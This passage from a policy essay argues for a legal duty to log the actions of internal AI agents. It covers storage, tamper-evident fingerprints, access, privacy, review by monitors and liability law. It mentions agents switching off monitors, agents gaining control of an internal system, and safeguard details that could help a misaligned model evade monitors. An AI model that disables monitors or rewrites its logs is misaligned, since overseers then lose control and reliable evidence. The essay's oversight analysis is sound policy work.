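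Four 24-terabyte hard drives would hold that. The rate is probably too high, since agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, and compression would shrink the text further.

However, the figure covers only what the agents write, not the output of their tools, the files and images they read, backup copies or the cost of reviewing the records. An agent's software also often sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a poorly designed log would store the same text many times. If all this made the archive a hundred times larger, it would reach 9.5 petabytes. OpenAI's review of its agents' past runs covers about 50 petabytes, so a 9.5-petabyte archive is well within what a large developer already stores.

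A developer could also keep different records for different periods. Anthropic's monitor checks about a billion decisions a month. A log of only the time, account, command and result, at an assumed 500 bytes per decision, would take up about 500 gigabytes a month, or 30 terabytes over five years. The developer could delete the full transcripts after a year or two, unless someone had flagged them.

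### Who holds the log, and who reads it

A record that the agent can alter is weak evidence, so a duty would have to require storage that the agent cannot write to and that reveals later changes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a prototype of such tamper-evident storage for agents on personal computers. The software computes a short digital fingerprint of every entry and combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, so any change to an entry changes the last fingerprint. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 takes 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes.

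The prototype does not protect against someone with full control of the computer, who could rewrite the log and compute new fingerprints. OpenAI's agents gained roughly that kind of control over one of the company's internal systems in the summer. A developer could guard against this by sending each day's last fingerprint to the AI Office. Officials could then check in 2028 whether anyone had rewritten the log of March 2027, without having received any transcripts before the check. The fingerprint would not restore deleted entries or show that the developer had recorded everything.

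Access can vary in how much detail a reader sees and how many records they can read. Under the distinctions Chan's team draws, the AI Office might routinely receive monthly totals and be able to search logs, with names removed, for events such as commands that stop a monitor. It would learn an engineer's name only if it showed a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approved.

Somebody should also read a few logs at random. Reporting deadlines start only when a company notices an incident, so a developer required to keep logs but not to read them would have a reason not to look. Internal auditors could do some of this reading if the company set up the kind of office discussed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), though they would still report to the company.

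### Trade secrets and a stolen archive

Transcripts of research agents contain source code, training methods and the results of failed experiments that competitors would like to have. The usual answer, which Charnock's team also gives, is to publish only summaries and show the details to regulators and trusted assessors through secure channels. The concern is easier to address for a logging duty, because a company can keep a log without showing it to anyone until there is a reason to.

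The risk of theft is harder to deal with. A thief might steal the code and model weights anyway, but the archive would also give them passwords that agents had typed and detailed information about what the monitors catch. Details about safeguards could also help a misaligned model evade them, for example if the archive ended up in a later model's training data.

A developer can remove passwords before storing an entry, encrypt the archive and keep the keys where no agent can reach them. These measures reduce the danger but don't eliminate it. The remaining risk is a good reason to limit how long the records are kept, and a stronger reason not to collect several developers' transcripts in one government archive, which would attract intelligence services interested in AI.

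### Staff privacy

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose and keep them no longer than necessary. Chan's team warn that information about agents may also be information about the people who use them, and that governments or companies could abuse it for surveillance.

Removing all names would defeat the purpose, because assessing a loss of control requires knowing what people tried to do and whether it worked. The log could instead identify each engineer by a code, with the key stored separately. The law could also forbid employers from using the logs for performance reviews. If an agent opened a file of customer data, the log could record the file's name and fingerprint without copying its contents.

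A statutory logging duty would make one part of GDPR compliance easier. A company that logs voluntarily has to justify the logging by its own legitimate interests. With a statutory duty, it could rely on a legal obligation instead, provided the law is proportionate. The law would need to set the retention period itself. If it required only an "appropriate" period, a developer could cite data minimisation and delete everything after a month.

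### Too much to read

The agents in the storage example would write 6 megabytes a second, or about 2,000 pages of text at 3,000 characters a page. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents, unlike people, can automatically produce detailed records of their activities, but that they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

Companies already deal with this by having AI monitors read the transcripts and pass a few to people. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* questions whether outsiders can tell how well this works. Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful acts a misaligned model might commit. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these, but not how many get past the later filters and reach a person. If monitors flagged 90% and the filters let half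 of those through, people would see only 45%. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything its employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Reviewing the logs is also the expensive part, as OpenAI's monitoring and its search of old runs have shown. But a duty to keep logs need not include a duty to read them all. Shops keep camera footage that nobody watches until something goes missing. Similarly, an investigator who knows the date and the account may need to read only a few transcripts.

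A better objection to sheer volume is Janssen's prediction that extra log entries add less and less if they do not show what an event meant legally or how it relates to other events. The prediction is untested, but it suggests that a regulator should require links between instructions, permissions and actions before it asks for more text.

### Slower research

Writing a log entry takes very little time. Zhang's prototype added less than 1.3 milliseconds to a typical action, while an agent may take seconds to decide on its next step. The prototype could handle about 400 actions a second. Anthropic's agents averaged at least 370 decisions a second in August, so a large developer would need to run several such logs in parallel. That would take some engineering but is hardly a barrier. Human approval slows agents far more, but a logging duty does not require it.

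The main effort would be connecting every agent and tool to the log, because researchers start agents on temporary machines, build new tools in an afternoon and change both the next day. Charnock's team expects most of the cost of its reports to come from the initial setup, although it did not analyse this cost. The same is probably true of logs. Setup would burden a small laboratory more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which is a reason to limit the duty to the most capable models.

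Competition is a harder problem to solve. A duty that applied only in the EU would give developers another reason to keep their agents in California, and European companies would have a compliance cost that their rivals avoided. The disadvantage would probably be small, since several American developers already record much of their agents' work.

### Could liability law do the same job?

Legislators could leave record keeping to the companies and let courts draw conclusions when evidence is missing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly does this. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person who makes a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product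 was defective.

The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so in this respect the directive covers internal use more clearly than the AI Act does. It could therefore cover an agent that staff use in Dublin, but probably not one that runs only in California, since putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the Union.

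It matters more that only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed. Nor could a patient whose records an agent had merely read, because a breach of privacy alone is not enough. If an agent switches off its monitor and harms nobody, there is no claimant for whom a court could order disclosure.

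The directive also covers only evidence that the manufacturer has at its disposal, so a developer that deleted a transcript under its normal policy months before anyone complained has probably not refused to disclose it. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but a developer that has not noticed an incident does not expect a lawsuit over it.

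The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped companies as well as individuals claim compensation for harm caused by someone's fault. It too would have applied only where someone had been harmed, but courts could have ordered a developer to preserve evidence as well as disclose it, a power that the AI Act's rules on models do not expressly provide. Those orders would have covered only high-risk systems, which would have excluded an ordinary coding agent. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

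Liability is also a poor fit for internal AI use because damages are paid only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that, unlike most products, a powerful AI can put the public at great risk when a company merely possesses it or uses it internally.

Liability could still help enforce a logging duty. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. A recital gives the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. If the EU required logs of internal agents, a developer without them could face this presumption in such a case, even if the AI Office had not noticed the breach.
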